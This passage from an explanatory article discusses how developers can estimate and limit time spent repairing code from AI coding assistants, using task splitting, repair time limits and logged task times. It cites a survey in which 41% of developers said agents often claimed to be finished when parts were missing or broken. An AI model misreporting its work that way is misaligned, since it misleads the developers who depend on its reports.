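A developer can split a task into pieces and test each one before requesting the next. When a test fails, the cause is probably in the latest piece, so she has less code to search and less to replace if she gives up. For example, she might divide a task that would take 60 minutes by hand into four 15-minute pieces. If she abandons a repair after 10 minutes and rewrites the piece by hand, she spends at most 25 minutes on the fault. If she instead generates the whole task at once and allows 30 minutes for repair, she could spend 90.

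Splitting the work also means more prompting and checking. In a survey of German software engineers, *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), one respondent complained that writing and refining prompts takes longer than writing the code "just about every time". Faults can also lie in how the pieces fit together, and the developer may then have to search every piece. A written design may help prevent such faults. In *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026), a report on one team's project, features built straight from prompts needed significantly more rework than those built from explicit specifications.

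The main evidence for splitting issues into steps comes from *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), which observed developers working on 33 issues with an agent. Those who went step by step solved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue description. But the developers chose their own approach, and may have handed over whole issues when they didn't know how to divide them. The sample was also too small for firm conclusions, according to the paper. Solved issues took more prompts on average than unsolved ones (10.3 compared with 7.1), so a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean less time.

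### Setting a time limit

A developer who decides in advance when to abandon a repair doesn't have to judge her chances after she has put in the effort. In the original example, a 30-minute limit followed by a rewrite cuts the average time spent on a fault from 90 minutes to 45. If she still allows 30 minutes for each fault, her average underestimate per task drops from 24 minutes to 0.4 × (45 − 30) = 6 minutes, even though she has learned nothing new about repairs.

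That example is unusually convenient because every short repair ends right at the time limit. Suppose instead that five of ten repairs take 20 minutes, three take 40 and two take 200. Writing the code by hand still takes 60 minutes.

| When she gives up | Average time per fault |
|---|---|
| Never | 62 min |
| At once | 60 min |
| After 20 minutes | 50 min |
| After 30 minutes | 55 min |
| After 40 minutes | 42 min |
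| After 60 minutes | 46 min |

In this example, it is safer to set the limit a little late than a little early. The 30-minute limit makes her discard three repairs that needed only ten more minutes, and she loses 50 minutes each time because the rewrite takes 60. If she waits until 60 minutes instead of 40, she wastes only another 20 minutes on each of the two long repairs.

The best limit also depends on how much of her time a replacement would take. If getting a working one from an agent would take 25 minutes of her time, including checks and any further repairs, she should discard faulty code at once.

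A developer who has set a time limit for a repair could extend it when the repair is nearly done, but she needs a good reason to think it is. An agent's claim that it has finished is a poor reason. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to be done when parts were missing or broken. Having found the cause of the bug is a better reason, since finding it is often the longest part of a repair, although a first diagnosis can be wrong.

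### Forecasting from a record

A record of past tasks lets a developer base her estimates on how long similar work took, which people tend to neglect when they plan. Suppose she logs her time on ten tasks with an AI assistant, including prompting, checking and repairs. From shortest to longest, they took 20, 25, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40, 45, 70 and 180 minutes.

The median task on the list took 32.5 minutes. If she plans the next ten on that basis, she will set aside 325 minutes. But the ten logged tasks took 500 minutes in total, an average of 50. If the next ten are similar, she will be almost three hours short, so she should get a better estimate by planning from the average.

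The average is the right figure for planning a week's work but a poor guess for any single task, since eight of the ten took less than 50 minutes. If a colleague asks when one task will be ready, the developer could say that half of the ten took about half an hour, nine took no more than 70 minutes, and one took three hours.

Ten tasks are also too few for a precise average. The average is 50 minutes, with a standard error of about 15 minutes, and it would drop to 36 minutes without the longest task. If one task in ten runs very long, she would need to log 29 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one long one. She should not delete the longest task as an outlier, because it is her only evidence of how long such tasks take.

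A developer can use the log to correct her forecast of how long she will take, but not her estimate of how much time the assistant saves, because the log includes no tasks done by hand.

Developers can judge repair effort better if they record times as they work instead of reconstructing them later. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* reports that an initial estimate of the project's AI costs, based on assumed prices, attributed 68% of the budget to defining the problem. The bills showed that the cost of each phase had depended on its length. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) recommends recording active time, how often a person stepped in, what kind of correction they made, and whether they kept the code. These records would let developers separate repair time from other work.

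A developer also has to use the log when making each new forecast, since the students Buehler and colleagues tested remained optimistic when they only recalled past finishing times. Yu and colleagues suggest that correcting the speedup illusion may require addressing people's beliefs directly, but they did not test a way to do so.

Large shared records can also show which tasks are likely to take the most effort. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a model on 33,707 changes submitted by agents. The fifth of changes that it rated most demanding included 69% of those that later drew the most reviews and comments. The number of lines and the files affected helped with the prediction, but the written descriptions were hardly better than guessing. The model was less accurate on projects it had not seen before, and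 it missed some small changes that looked safe and then stalled. It also predicted comments, which are only a rough guide to hours of repair.

### When the remedies cost too much

At two minutes a task, the ten-task log takes 20 minutes. A more accurate forecast doesn't by itself make the work faster, but the log is worth the time when the forecast changes a decision, such as which tasks to give the assistant or what deadline to promise.

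New models also arrive faster than one person can build up a record. Developers on the same team could pool their logs, and Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld found that other people's measured times also improved predictions. Until developers have enough data on a new model, they are usually safer assuming the old model's fault rate. If the new model is better, that rate will be too high, which is the less harmful error. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a worker who thinks an assistant errs a tenth as often as it does loses almost five times as much as one who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does, provided faults are common enough to be worth looking for. The loss includes the later harm from missed faults.

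Extra checking can also use up the time it was meant to save. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found that 69% felt they spent less time on their work overall. But reviewing was the only activity that did not seem to take less time on average. One respondent said the time spent asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure had gone up.

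Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much time a fault adds. In the original example, suppose that agreeing on tests adds 10 minutes to every task and halves the chance of a fault to 20%. The average task then takes 25 + 0.2 × 90 = 43 minutes instead of 51. But if the developer already gives up on repairs after 30 minutes, a fault adds only 45 minutes on average. With the tests, her average task would take 25 + 0.2 × 45 = 34 minutes, one minute longer than without them.
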